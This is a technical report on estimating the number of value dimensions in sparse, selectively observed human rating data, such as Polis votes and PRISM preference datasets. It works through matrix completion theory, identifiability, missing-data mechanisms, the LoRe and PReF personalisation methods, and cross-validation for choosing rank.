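# Estimating how many dimensions human value disagreement has when ratings are sparse and selectively observed

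## What a value dimension is and what it means to count them

When a large group of people judges a large set of statements, posts or AI-written answers, their disagreements tend to fall into patterns. Someone who objects to one statement about taxation will usually object to certain others. Political scientists, psychologists and builders of recommender systems describe these patterns by giving each person and each item a position on a few hidden axes, then predicting a judgement from the two positions. Choosing the number of axes has been a problem for about as long as psychologists have fitted such models, which they have done since Charles Spearman's work of 1904. Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, still called the choice "surprisingly difficult". It is harder when most of the judgements are missing, and harder still when they are missing for reasons related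 to what they would have been.

The data form a rating matrix, with a row for each person, a column for each item and a judgement in each cell that somebody has filled. Most cells stay empty. On Polis, an online consultation platform, participants agree or disagree with short statements and can add new ones while the vote is running. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that participants had access to less than half of the statements. In one of the Polis data sets used in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), each of 1,000 voters judged 20 of 1,719 comments, or about 1%.

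### From positions to ratings

The standard model splits a rating into a systematic part and noise, Y = M + noise. For person i and item j the systematic part is

Mᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + … , with K products in all.

Here m is the overall average. The person effect aᵢ is high for people who rate everything generously, and the item effect bⱼ is high for items that nearly everyone likes. Each axis is a value dimension, and each product multiplies the person's position on one axis by the item's position on the same axis. The product raises the rating when the two positions have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The noise covers whatever remains, such as mood, misreading, and rounding a graded opinion to a whole number of stars.

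Statisticians have combined row effects, column effects and a few products since at least 1923, according to *Lasso ANOVA Decompositions for Matrix and Tensor Data* (2017). Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, uses the same formula with a single product (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026). *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fits a closely related model to people's choices between AI responses.

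Why a product, when it seems more natural to say that people like what is near them? For a choice between two outcomes the two ideas coincide. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, give the derivation for votes in a legislature. A member at position θ compares the outcome of a yes vote, at ζ, with the outcome of a no vote, at ψ, and dislikes each in proportion to its squared distance. The advantage of voting yes is then

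−(θ − ζ)² + (θ − ψ)² = (ψ² − ζ²) + 2(ζ − ψ)θ.

The θ² terms cancel, leaving an item effect plus the member's position times a weight specific to the bill. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) objects that squared distances violate the triangle inequality, and instead places members and bills in a space with ordinary distances. A table of ordinary distances generally has a higher rank than the number of axes in the space, so a dimension count under one model does not carry over to the other.

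An invented example shows how the products work. Four people rate four statements from 1 to 7. Ana and Ben are on the economic left, and Carla and Dev are on the right. Ana and Carla trust official institutions, but Ben and Dev do not. The numbers in brackets show the best fit with one axis.

| | A: Raise taxes to fund the public health agency | B: Raise taxes on firms that regulators shield | C: Cut taxes, as the central bank advises | D: Cut taxes and close the public health agency |
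|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 (6) | 5 (6) | 3 (2) | 1 (2) |
| Ben | 5 (6) | 7 (6) | 1 (2) | 3 (2) |
| Carla | 3 (2) | 1 (2) | 7 (6) | 5 (6) |
| Dev | 1 (2) | 3 (2) | 5 (6) | 7 (6) |

Every row and column averages 4, so person and item effects are zero and all the variation is disagreement. On the economic axis, Ana and Ben are at +1, Carla and Dev at −1, statements A and B at +2, and C and D at −2. Multiplying each person's position by each statement's and adding 4 gives the bracketed numbers, each one point away from the actual rating. A second axis, for trust, puts Ana and Carla at +1, Ben and Dev at −1, statements A and C at +1, and B and D at −1. Adding the products from this axis reproduces every rating exactly.

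A singular value measures how much of a matrix one such component accounts for. After we subtract the average of 4 from this table, the two singular values are 8 and 4. Their squares, 64 and 16, add up to the total squared variation of 80, so the economic axis accounts for four fifths of the disagreement and the trust axis for the other fifth.

Whether there is one axis or two matters in practice. Suppose people choose a policy by majority vote and each prefers whatever lies closest to their own position. On one axis, the median person's position cannot lose to any alternative, so "the middle" has a definite meaning. With two axes, every proposal loses to some other proposal for almost any spread of opinion. The number of axes also matters for systems that reward agreement across a divide, because a system with one axis can register agreement across only one divide.

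### Rank, detectable dimensions and predictive dimensions

Some published numbers of dimensions are design choices rather than estimates. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that Polis fills each missing vote with the average for that statement, then reduces the table to two dimensions so that it fits on a screen. Researchers who do estimate the number may be estimating any of three quantities.

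One way to count value dimensions is by rank, the smallest number of axes that reproduces the noise-free matrix M exactly after the average effects of persons and items are removed. These effects must be removed first because they can add to the rank. Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, point out that item effects alone raise the rank of the full matrix from K to K + 1. If the table is complete, an analyst can remove the effects by subtracting row and column means and adding back the overall mean. In a sparse table, however, the means are estimates, and any error in them stays in the data the analyst then decomposes.

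The rank also depends on the response scale. If every 5 and 7 in the table above becomes "agree" and every 1 and 3 becomes "disagree", Ana and Ben answer identically, as do Carla and Dev, and the trust axis disappears from the noise-free answers. In real data, noise can bring some of it back, since it would push Ana into disagreeing with B more often than with A. *On the Complexity of Opinions and Online Discussions* (Upadhyay, De and colleagues, 2018) uses the measure that suits such data, the sign-rank, which is the lowest rank of any matrix of numbers with the same pattern of pluses and minuses as the data. The sign-rank can be far below the ordinary rank. For example, a square table with pluses on the diagonal and minuses everywhere else has full rank at any size from three upwards, but its sign-rank stays at three.

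In one day of comment threads on Yahoo's news, finance and sports services, their method fitted about 25% of discussions with one dimension and needed two for about 60%. Those figures do not translate directly into value dimensions. The method had to reproduce every vote without error, so a careless click could add an axis. The model also had no item effects, so it needed two axes for a thread with one comment that everybody likes and another that splits the voters, where one axis would be enough if the model included an item effect for popularity.

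Rank is a property of M, which nobody observes. In noisy ratings, an analyst can hope to find only the number of detectable dimensions, those strong enough to be distinguished from noise in the data at hand. Owen and Wang review the theory for large complete matrices with equal noise in every cell. In that theory, the noise variance and the shape of the matrix set a sharp threshold, and no method based on singular values can separate a dimension weaker than that threshold from noise. They also see no reason why the real quantities behind a table should be few. M could therefore have a rank of forty but only three detectable dimensions.

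Including a detectable dimension can make the reconstruction of M worse, because the analyst has to estimate a position on it for every person and every item, and those estimates carry errors. For dimensions just above the detection threshold, the errors outweigh the gain. Owen and Wang call such dimensions "harmful". They measure the squared error in recovering M. The expected squared error in predicting a new rating with independent noise is that error plus the noise variance, so both measures rank models the same way. A dimension is predictive if including it lowers the error on judgements not used in fitting. In this ideal setting, the number of predictive dimensions is at most the number of detectable ones, which is at most the rank.

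In a study by Eldagla and colleagues, the gap between the counts is wide. They fitted a direction of preference shared by everyone, plus personal deviations from it, to two collections of human choices between AI responses. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal deviations changed accuracy on unseen choices by −0.0007, with a spread of 0.0019. On PRISM, a user's own fitted direction predicted no better than a randomly chosen other user's. The number of predictive dimensions of disagreement was therefore zero under their set-up. When they planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, the method found it and accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. This rules out a broken estimator, but it doesn't rule out real dimensions of disagreement that are weaker or take another form.

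Selective observation, the main difficulty in what follows, can break the ordering of the three counts by adding a pattern to the recorded ratings that is not in M. An estimate is inflated if it is above the number of dimensions in the complete matrix and deflated if it is below.

### Why a count does not name the axes

We can give the same four people new coordinates. Ana moves to (2, 0), Ben to (0, 2), Carla to (0, −2) and Dev to (−2, 0). Statements A, B, C and D move to (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). Multiplying each person's coordinates by the matching coordinates of each statement, summing the products and adding back the 4 gives the same sixteen ratings. For example, Ana's rating of A is 4 + 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 7. But the axes now have different meanings. One runs from the trusting left to the distrustful right, and the other from the distrustful left to the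 trusting right. An analyst could not tell from any rating which description is correct, because both predict every rating identically.

In general, if we mix the people's axes in any invertible way and apply the reverse mixing to the items, every sum of products stays the same. Mixing changes which axes we have but not how many. Requiring the axes to be uncorrelated does not identify the real ones either, because in the example the four people's positions on the two axes are uncorrelated in both descriptions. Finding two dimensions therefore does not justify speaking of two independent values. Analysts usually choose a version by convention. Andreou and Sirivianos, for example, rotate their axes so that the first is the largest source of disagreement among notes.

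Under stronger assumptions, the data can determine the axes, so they need not be chosen by convention. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) shows that the axes can be rotated with complete freedom only when people's positions follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If positions on the true axes are statistically independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, with most people near zero and a few far out, the classical Varimax procedure can recover those axes. Whether political or moral positions are independent in this sense is an empirical question, and anyone naming an axis on this basis would first have to argue that they are.

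Even the number of dimensions depends on whether positions on an axis can be negative, and all counts in this report assume they can. If they can't, representing two people with opposite preferences takes a second axis pointing the other way. Eldagla and colleagues compared their method, which allows negative positions, with an earlier one, LoRe, which doesn't. On artificial data, LoRe reached an accuracy of 0.888 with two axes, and their method reached 0.890 with one.

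A small count also doesn't prove that people have few underlying traits. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, proves that for certain families of functions, including functions of the distance between two points, a table built from any number of traits lies close to a matrix whose rank grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. Budzinskiy also shows that a popular broader version of this claim, covering smooth functions in general, is false. Even where the guarantee holds, it is weak for tables of ordinary size. In a worked example, it is uninformative until the table has nearly 19,000 rows and columns, and at 100,000 it still allows a rank of 21,713. So a table of opinions built from many traits can have few dimensions, but these results don't guarantee that it will.

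### Why a cell is empty

Each cell has an observation probability, the chance that its judgement ends up in the data. Statisticians distinguish three cases by what that probability depends on.

Data are missing completely at random when every cell has the same chance of being observed, whatever the judgement in it. An example is a survey that randomly draws 20 statements for each respondent and gets an answer to all of them. Data are missing at random, a weaker condition despite the similar name, when the chance of observing a cell depends only on recorded information. An adaptive exam meets this condition because it picks each question from the answers already given, so the gaps are uneven but depend only on recorded answers. Data are missing not at random when the chance depends on the missing judgement itself or on unrecorded traits that also shape it. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2021),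 in *Causal Matrix Completion*, give the example of a user who loathes horror films and so rarely watches or rates them. In this report, "selective observation" means that data are missing not at random.

A real platform can mix these. Polis draws statements at random with weights from a priority function, and if those weights depend only on logged quantities, that step by itself leaves the data missing at random. But participants can leave at any time, and some may leave because of what they were reading.

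Selective observation can depend on a person's underlying position or on their particular response, and many later results depend on this distinction. The horror example is of the first kind. The user avoids the film because of a standing dislike, which is part of M, and has no reaction to it that could influence the choice. Agarwal and colleagues' method assumes that observation may depend on M in any way but, given M, does not depend on the noise. Selection depends on the response when, for example, someone reads a post and presses a button only if their reaction is strong. Sportisse, Boyer and Josse (2018), in *Imputation and low-rank estimation with Missing Not At Random data*, call the pure form of this "self-masked", where whether a value is missing depends on that value alone, as when people with high incomes decline to state them.

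Suppose a person's systematic rating of an item is 0, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the person's position determines whether the rating is recorded, the recorded rating still averages 0, and selection distorts only which cells are filled. If only positive reactions are recorded, the average recorded rating is about 0.8, and collecting more ratings in the same way won't remove that bias.

The labels in the literature do not reliably match this distinction. Agarwal and colleagues note that many papers on incomplete matrices use "not at random" for both of the weaker conditions. Chen and Li call their missingness "ignorable", but they require only that observation be independent of the ratings given the person and item parameters. This condition allows the horror-hater but excludes the selective button-presser.

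### A running example

Methods are easier to compare on an example where the true number of dimensions is known. Suppose 1,000 people could each rate 1,000 statements, giving a matrix with a million cells, and each rating includes noise with variance 1. The first value dimension adds variance 0.3 per cell and the second adds 0.03, so the matrix without noise has rank two. Only 2% of the cells are observed. That is 20,000 ratings, or about 20 per person and 20 per statement.

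In a typical cell, the first dimension shifts the rating by about 0.55 points and the second by about 0.17, against noise of about 1 point. If the analyst knew all the average effects and everyone's exact positions on the first dimension, the expected squared error on a new rating would be 1.03. Knowing the exact positions on the second dimension too would lower it to 1.00, so the second dimension can reduce this error by at most 3%. Both dimensions would still be easy to detect in the complete matrix, where their singular values would be about 548 and 173, compared with up to about 63 for pure noise. But an analyst with 20,000 ratings must estimate 2,000 positions for each dimension and some 2,000 average effects, with only about 20 ratings per person.

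## When the observed ratings can determine the number of dimensions

A table of ratings may not determine the number of dimensions, even when the ratings contain no noise. Suppose every observed cell shows the exact value of M. An analyst could compute the rank of M from the complete matrix, but with a sparse table has to consider its completions, meaning complete matrices that agree with every observed cell. For some patterns of observed cells, the completion of lowest rank has the same rank as M. For other patterns, the same table can have completions of rank one, two and fifty.

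### Counting ratings against parameters

A rank-r matrix for n people and m items has r(n + m − r) free parameters. Each person and each item has r positions, which makes r(n + m) numbers. But an analyst can mix the axes freely, and a mixing of r axes has r² numbers, so r² of the parameters are redundant. (Person and item effects, left out here, would add about n + m more.)

In the running example, with 1,000 people, 1,000 statements and 20,000 ratings, a two-dimensional model has 3,996 parameters. A ten-dimensional model has 19,900 and an eleven-dimensional model has 21,879, more than the number of ratings. *Typical and Generic Ranks in Matrix Completion* (Bernstein, Blekherman and Sinn, 2018) uses this count to bound the generic completion rank of a pattern of observed cells, the lowest rank at which a model can reproduce randomly chosen numbers in those cells. For the running example it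 is at least eleven. An exact fit with two dimensions would therefore be strong evidence of structure, but a model at or above the generic rank may fit exactly even if the ratings have no structure.

That rank can be very low. We can draw the ratings as a graph, with a dot for each person and each item and a line joining each person to every item they rated. If the lines form no loops, one axis fits almost any ratings. We can place one person at position 1 and give each item that person rated a position equal to its rating. Those items fix the positions of the other people who rated them, and so on outwards. Without loops, this procedure sets each position only once, so no conflict can arise.

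When there are only about as many observed ratings as parameters, the lowest rank that fits can depend on the ratings' values. For example, a four-by-four table with an empty diagonal has twelve observed cells, and a rank-two matrix of that size has twelve parameters. Bernstein and colleagues show that random numbers in those cells sometimes have a rank-two completion and sometimes need rank three. Dressler and Krone (2020), in *Multiple typical ranks in matrix completion*, find whole families of patterns with two possible ranks. It is therefore safer to have clearly more ratings than parameters.

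### Why enough ratings in total is not sufficient

Suppose Eva and Finn rate only statements about tax, while Gita and Hugo rate only statements about policing. The plain numbers below are their ratings, given as differences from the average. The brackets show two ways to fill each empty cell.

| | Raise the top tax rate | Cut the top tax rate | Limit police stops | Allow more police stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
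| Eva | 2 | −2 | (2 or 0) | (−2 or 0) |
| Finn | −2 | 2 | (−2 or 0) | (2 or 0) |
| Gita | (2 or 0) | (−2 or 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Hugo | (−2 or 0) | (2 or 0) | −2 | 2 |

The bracketed values of 2 and −2 come from one shared axis, with Eva and Gita at +1 and Finn and Hugo at −1. In that case, people who want higher taxes also want fewer police stops. The zeros come from two separate axes, one for tax and one for policing, with each pair neutral on the topic it never saw. Both explanations reproduce all eight ratings. Even if the analyst knew there was only one axis, the ratings would not determine how views on tax and policing are related. Reversing the signs of Gita, Hugo and the two policing statements changes no observed rating, but then people who want higher taxes want more police stops.

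More ratings of the same kind don't help. Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 statements are each split into two equal groups, and each group of people rates all 500 statements in a different group. The analyst has 500,000 ratings, about 125 times the number of parameters in a two-dimensional model, but still can't tell whether disagreement has one dimension or two. The missing half of the ratings could add hundreds more dimensions.

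Ratings across the divide help determine the number of dimensions. Suppose Eva gives "Limit police stops" a 1. One shared axis can still fit if the analyst rescales the policing positions, but it then predicts that Finn would give the same statement −1 and that Gita would give "Raise the top tax rate" a 4. One more rating across the divide, from Finn or Gita, would test one of these predictions. Randomly assigning statements to people would supply many such ratings.

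Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2015) give the general rule in *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*. In a model with r dimensions, a statement's position can't be determined from fewer than r ratings. Exactly r ratings are just enough to determine it once the people's positions are known, so they provide no information about the people. Each rating beyond r adds one constraint on the people's positions. For example, with two dimensions, any three people's ratings can be weighted so that they sum to zero, using the same weights for every statement. Each statement that all three have rated therefore gives one equation for the weights.

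The analyst needs r(n − r) non-redundant constraints to determine the people's positions, up to mixing. Constraints that involve only p people can include at most r(p − r) non-redundant ones. In a two-dimensional model, ten people therefore supply at most 16, however many statements they rate. If the analyst can choose r(n − r) constraints so that no subset exceeds the limit for the people it involves, only finitely many rank-r completions exist, and otherwise there are infinitely many.

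In the split example with 1,000 people, a one-dimensional model needs 999 constraints, but the two halves can supply at most 499 each, or 998 in total. The missing constraint is the one that would fix the scale of one half relative to the other. In the running example, a two-dimensional model needs 1,996 constraints, and 1,000 statements with about 20 ratings each supply about 18,000 to choose from.

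Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues also prove that randomly placed ratings meet the condition with high probability, but their guarantee is conservative. For 1,000 people and 95% confidence, it requires about 131 ratings per statement and more statements than the running example has. An analyst can instead use a computer to test the actual pattern of observed ratings. The test assigns random positions to all people and statements. The pattern passes if every small change in those positions, other than a mixing of the axes, alters at least one observed rating.

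Software may fail to find the completed matrix even when the observed ratings allow only one. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues generated patterns with only r + 1 ratings per column that provably had a single completion, but their algorithm returned a wrong matrix in every trial.

### Confirming a rank nobody knew beforehand

The rule above takes r as given. Ashraphijuo, Wang and Aggarwal (2017), in *Rank Determination for Low-Rank Data Completion*, ask what an analyst can conclude when r is unknown. Suppose the pattern passes the test for r dimensions and the analyst finds a completion of rank r. If M had more than r dimensions, its entries would have to satisfy, by coincidence, equations that only a rank-r matrix has to satisfy. They conclude that the true rank is at most r, and equals r if no completion has a lower rank.

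As stated, the theorem also covers patterns with only as many observed ratings as parameters, and it fails for them. For example, a two-by-two table with three observed cells meets the theorem's conditions for one dimension. But almost any such table can be completed at rank one, even if its true rank is two, because no rating is left over to test the fit.

In plain words, then, observed ratings confirm r dimensions under these conditions:

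- They tie all the people and statements together tightly enough to leave only finitely many r-dimensional completions.
- They outnumber the parameters.
- A model with r axes reproduces them exactly, and no model with fewer does.

Even this holds only for "almost every" matrix, which excludes exact coincidences among positions. If tax statements depend only on a tax axis and policing statements only on a policing axis, each statement's position is exactly zero on one axis, which counts as such a coincidence. Suppose a single rating across the divide is added to the split example with 500,000 ratings. The pattern of observed ratings then passes the test for one dimension, the ratings far outnumber the parameters, and one axis fits, so the theorem gives one dimension, even though there may be two. Anyone who suspects that different topics have different axes should want several ratings across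 every divide, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single rating.

The tables in this literature are also much fuller than opinion data such as the running example, where 2% of the cells are observed. Ashraphijuo and colleagues simulated tables of 300 by 15,000 with true ranks up to 50, and filled them in with a standard algorithm that seeks the completion with the smallest sum of singular values. The resulting rank was close to the true rank when 54% or 58% of the cells were observed, and less close at 46% and 50%.

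Noisy ratings behave like the random numbers in the definition of the generic completion rank, so an exact completion of the running example would need at least eleven dimensions, although only two are real. *On Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Robust Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2017) extends the analysis to tables with a few corrupted entries, but in opinion data every rating contains some error. The analyst therefore has to look for a number of dimensions that fits the ratings well enough rather than exactly, for instance by cross-validation. No such method can determine the rank if the pattern of observed ratings would leave it undetermined even without noise.

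### PRISM, where almost nobody judges the same response

Data on AI responses can come close to the worst possible pattern. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents ratings by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. The project sought value-laden and cross-cultural topics on which people disagree, but participants wrote their own prompts, so nearly every response was rated by only one person.

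In the picture of dots and lines, each participant is the centre of a separate star. There are no loops, so one axis can fit any ratings. Even that axis is unnecessary, because setting each response's item effect to its single rating reproduces the whole table. If every response has its own free position, PRISM can't show whether people agree or disagree.

Two methods for personalising language models get round this by computing an item's position from its text. Both build on reward models, which score a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give user i the score

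scoreᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · A e(x, y)

for response y to prompt x. Here e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, that an existing reward model computes from the text. The matrix A turns the embedding into B scores, one for each "basis function", and wᵢ holds the user's weights on them. The difference between two responses' scores gives the probability that the user prefers one to the other. During training, the embedding stays fixed while the method learns A and the weights. Two people who never saw the same response can now inform each other's estimates, because A is the same for both.

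PReF, the method Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, has the same structure but trains a small language model to produce the basis functions. They describe learning without overlapping judgements as "ill-posed", so they kept PRISM's participants and prompts but simulated the judgements. They selected 2,262 controversial prompts and paired a response to each with a version that another model had rewritten to suit a randomly drawn participant. GPT-4o then judged each pair as 50 different participants, based on their profiles. This produced about 110,000 preferences, or 3% of the full matrix.

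Computing positions from text replaces the missing overlap with the assumption that responses with similar features have similar positions on every value dimension. The features must therefore capture whatever people disagree about. LoRe also assumes that each dimension is a weighted sum of the embedding's 4,096 numbers. If two answers differ in how much they defer to religious authority but the embedding barely reflects the difference, LoRe can't find that dimension, however strongly people feel about it.

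### How LoRe and PReF chose their numbers

Bose and colleagues used cross-validation to choose B, the number of basis functions in LoRe, from a list that ranged from 2 to 50. They report neither the chosen value nor the accuracy at each value. Each person's weights on the basis functions must be non-negative and sum to one, so people can differ in at most B − 1 independent ways. Because the list starts at 2, they did not test B = 1, the model in which everyone has the same preferences.

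LoRe had very little data per person on PRISM. Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six dialogues and split the rest into 643 users for learning the basis functions and 643 new users for testing them. They had on average 3.84 comparisons per training user and 3.87 per new user. The training set held about 2,470 comparisons, while a single basis function has 4,096 coefficients. Unless the embeddings are linearly dependent, one function shared by everybody could therefore match any set of training choices. With five basis functions, the second value on the list, a typical user already has as many free weights as comparisons. So all the evidence about the number of dimensions must come from held-out choices.

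On those, LoRe predicted 71.0% correctly, against 62.5% for one shared function on the same embeddings. This gain is evidence for at least one dimension of disagreement only if it comes from personal differences. It is hard to say how much of it does, because Bose and colleagues didn't try swapping users' weights. When Eldagla and colleagues made a similar swap on PRISM, a user's own fitted direction predicted no better than a random other user's. LoRe's results on a second dataset add to the doubt. For summaries of Reddit posts, it had 150 training comparisons per user, about forty times as many as in PRISM, but its advantage over a shared function was only 2.8 points. PRISM's participants may be more varied, which could explain the larger gain from much less personal data, but the gain should still be checked.

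For PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues plotted accuracy on the simulated PRISM preferences against the number of basis functions, with 40 judgements from each user. Gains diminished beyond six functions, and the singular values of the training matrix levelled off at about the same point. They used six. For another dataset, they built their own simulated users from seven opposed pairs of traits, such as verbose against concise, and used eight functions. The extra function may have captured what all the simulated users liked.

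### Values or features?

PReF's figure of six is best read as describing GPT-4o's portrayals of PRISM participants. A language model working from a profile may exaggerate the listed traits and miss what the profile leaves out. The rewritten responses also differ mainly in ways that another model predicted would suit some user. Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 real volunteers, using basis functions learned from the dataset with seven trait pairs. Based on the volunteers' choices, the personalised answers had a 67% win rate over GPT-4o's standard ones. So functions learned from simulated users can be useful to real people, but the test didn't vary the number of functions.

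LoRe learns from real choices, but its features come from a reward model trained to give one score for everybody, which may not preserve the features on which people disagree. Cross-validation therefore selects, at best, the number of dimensions that these features can express and that four comparisons per person can reveal. If the features miss some of the values on which people disagree, that number would be too low. Refitting the model with different embeddings would test whether the number depends on the features. A stronger test needs data in which many people judge the same responses. An analyst could then estimate each response's position from the judgments instead of from embeddings, and compare the resulting number of dimensions with LoRe's.

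Some work sets the number of dimensions in advance instead of estimating it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system in which personal reward models of the LoRe type vote on an AI's answers. Its demonstration uses six dimensions because a moral psychology questionnaire distinguishes six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The match with PReF's six is a coincidence. Freedman notes that learned basis functions are "not inherently interpretable", whereas the six foundations already have names. With those axes given, 20 comparisons per simulated person were enough to order about 90% of response pairs correctly, but placing people on known axes is much easier than finding out how many axes there are.

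### Which people the data must include

Models of this kind also need raters whose preferences for different qualities don't always rise and fall together. If everyone who values brevity in a response values formality to exactly the same degree, the model can't separate the two from their choices and counts them as one dimension. The mistake becomes apparent only when the model is applied to someone who likes brief, informal answers.

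Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, formalizes this as a condition that users' weight vectors must span every direction of the shared representation in which an error could change which response is best for somebody. The condition holds whenever the weight vectors span all the dimensions of the model. When it holds, a simple learner's total shortfall from giving people less than their best response stays bounded, however long it runs. Kang proves that when the condition fails, the shortfall of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

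Kang also assumes that each user's best response beats the next best by a fixed margin, and that the set of candidate models is closed and bounded. Under those assumptions, models that come arbitrarily close to agreeing on every user's scores must eventually recommend the same responses, which seems to rule out the failure the theorem describes. The half of the result about failure therefore needs some caution, but the sufficient condition is unaffected.

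Kang assumes the number of dimensions is known, so the result can't be used to estimate it. The result does distinguish having many raters from having varied ones. In the main simulation, ten users were enough for a ten-dimensional model because their weights spanned all ten dimensions, but the learner ran for 400,000 comparisons, or about 40,000 per user. PRISM has far more people, and probably far more variety among them, but LoRe's training data has only about four comparisons per person.

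## Cross-validation on held-out ratings

Bose and colleagues chose LoRe's number of basis functions by cross-validation, a common way to count dimensions in noisy ratings. The analyst hides some ratings, fits models with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and keeps the number whose model best predicts the hidden ones. This estimates the number of predictive dimensions.

### The procedure

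For a rating matrix with gaps, the steps are as follows.

1. Split the observed ratings at random into groups of equal size, called folds. Five is a usual number.
2. Hide one fold and fit a model to the other four for each candidate number of dimensions K, starting at zero.
3. Predict every hidden rating from each model and record the squared error.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds hidden in turn.
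5. Average the squared errors for each K, choose the K with the lowest average, and refit that model to all the ratings.

The model with K = 0 contains only the average effects of people and items. It belongs on the list because without it, an analyst can't discover that the ratings contain no predictable disagreement.

Step 2 requires a way of fitting axes to an incomplete table. Perry (2009), in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*, uses an algorithm that first fills each empty cell with its column's average. It then computes the best K-axis approximation of the filled table, replaces the filled-in values with the approximation's, and repeats until the fit to the known ratings stops improving. The algorithm can stop at a fit that is not the best one, and the best fit with two axes need not contain the best fit with one. A bump in the curve of errors may therefore come from the fitting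 rather than the ratings.

In the running example, five-fold cross-validation trains on 16,000 ratings and hides 4,000 each time. The second dimension can lower the squared error by at most 0.03. But each person has only about 16 training ratings, and estimating one more position from them by least squares adds about 1/16, or 0.06, to the error, even if the analyst already knows every statement's position. Cross-validation will therefore usually choose one dimension, which is the right choice for predicting ratings from this much data, although the rank is two.

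### Why the analyst can't just leave out people

In most uses of cross-validation, the analyst leaves out whole cases, which here would mean whole people. Perry explains that this fails because the remaining people's ratings determine the items' positions but contain no information about where a left-out person stands. To place that person on the axes, the analyst has to use the same ratings that the model is then supposed to predict. Each extra axis lets the model follow those ratings more closely, so the error falls as K rises, whatever the true number of dimensions. For example, if 1,000 items had complete ratings that were pure noise, the right number of axes would be zero, but each added axis would still lower the apparent error by about a thousandth of its starting value.

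The way out is to place people using some of their ratings and test the model on others. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, do this with a rectangular block. They hide the ratings that some of the people gave to some of the items, which leaves three other blocks. Call the hidden people's ratings of the other items P, the other people's ratings of the hidden items Q, and the other people's ratings of the other items R. The prediction for the hidden block is

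P × (R_K)⁺ × Q,

where R_K is the best approximation of R with K axes and the sign ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of division for matrices. If each block were a single number, a model with one axis would predict p × q / r. Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact when there is no noise and both the full table and R have rank K.

Suppose we hide Ana's rating of statement A, which was 7, in the example of four people and four statements from the first section. We subtract the average of 4 from every rating, so R is the three-by-three table of Ben, Carla and Dev's adjusted ratings of B, C and D. With one axis the formula predicts 4.9 for Ana's hidden rating, and with two it predicts exactly 7.

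In Owen and Perry's analysis, small blocks lead to too many dimensions and large ones to too few. Hiding half the rows and half the columns worked well in their simulations. Splitting the people and the items into two halves each gives four blocks of this size, so each K needs four fits. Roy, Ghosh and Basu (2025), in *Robust Rank Estimation for Noisy Matrices*, object that blocks of this size make the method very slow, but that is true only if the analyst tries every possible block.

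The block method can miss a dimension that involves few people or few items, because it may fall entirely inside the hidden block and leave no trace in the other three. Owen and Perry welcome this when the dimension is only a single outlying cell, but they warn that the method may underestimate the number of dimensions in a table with many small, tight clusters. They suggest mixing all the rows and all the columns at random before the split, which spreads every dimension over the whole table.

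The block method can't be used on most opinion data, because it requires P, Q and R to be complete. The alternative is to hide scattered cells. Li, Levina and Zhu (2019), in *Network cross-validation by edge sampling*, developed a method that does this for networks, where each cell records whether two members are linked. Their algorithm puts each pair of members into the training set with a fixed probability, usually 0.9. It sets the hidden cells to zero, divides the whole table by that probability to make up for the zeros, and takes the best approximation with K axes. It then compares this approximation with the hidden cells, and the analyst repeats the process with new random splits.

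In simulated networks of 1,200 members in five equal groups, with about 30 links each, this method found the right type of model and the right number of groups in all 200 trials. An earlier method that splits the members instead of the pairs succeeded in at most 4% of them.

Filling with zeros and dividing by 0.9 is legitimate because the analyst created the gaps and gave every pair the same chance of being hidden. In a sparse rating matrix, most gaps existed before the analyst hid anything. If some cells were more likely to be observed than others, filling the empty ones with zeros would make the pattern of who rated what look like opinion. For ratings, it is safer to hide scattered cells and use a fit like Perry's, which uses only the observed cells.

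### Errors that remain when cells are missing at random

Even if every cell has the same chance of being observed, the chosen K can be too high or too low. Li and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the probability of choosing too few dimensions goes to zero as the network grows. They offer no such guarantee against choosing too many, and they describe this gap as a known problem with cross-validation. A model with K + 1 dimensions can fit any pattern that a model with K dimensions can, so the two often predict almost equally well, and which has the lower error is then a matter of chance.

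Owen and Perry's calculation shows how small the difference can be. For a complete table of pure noise with variance 1, the expected error is 1 with no axes and about 1 + 1/(√a + √b)² with one false axis, where a and b are the numbers of rows and columns left for fitting. If half the rows and half the columns of a 1,000 × 1,000 table are hidden, the expected error with one false axis is about 1.0005.

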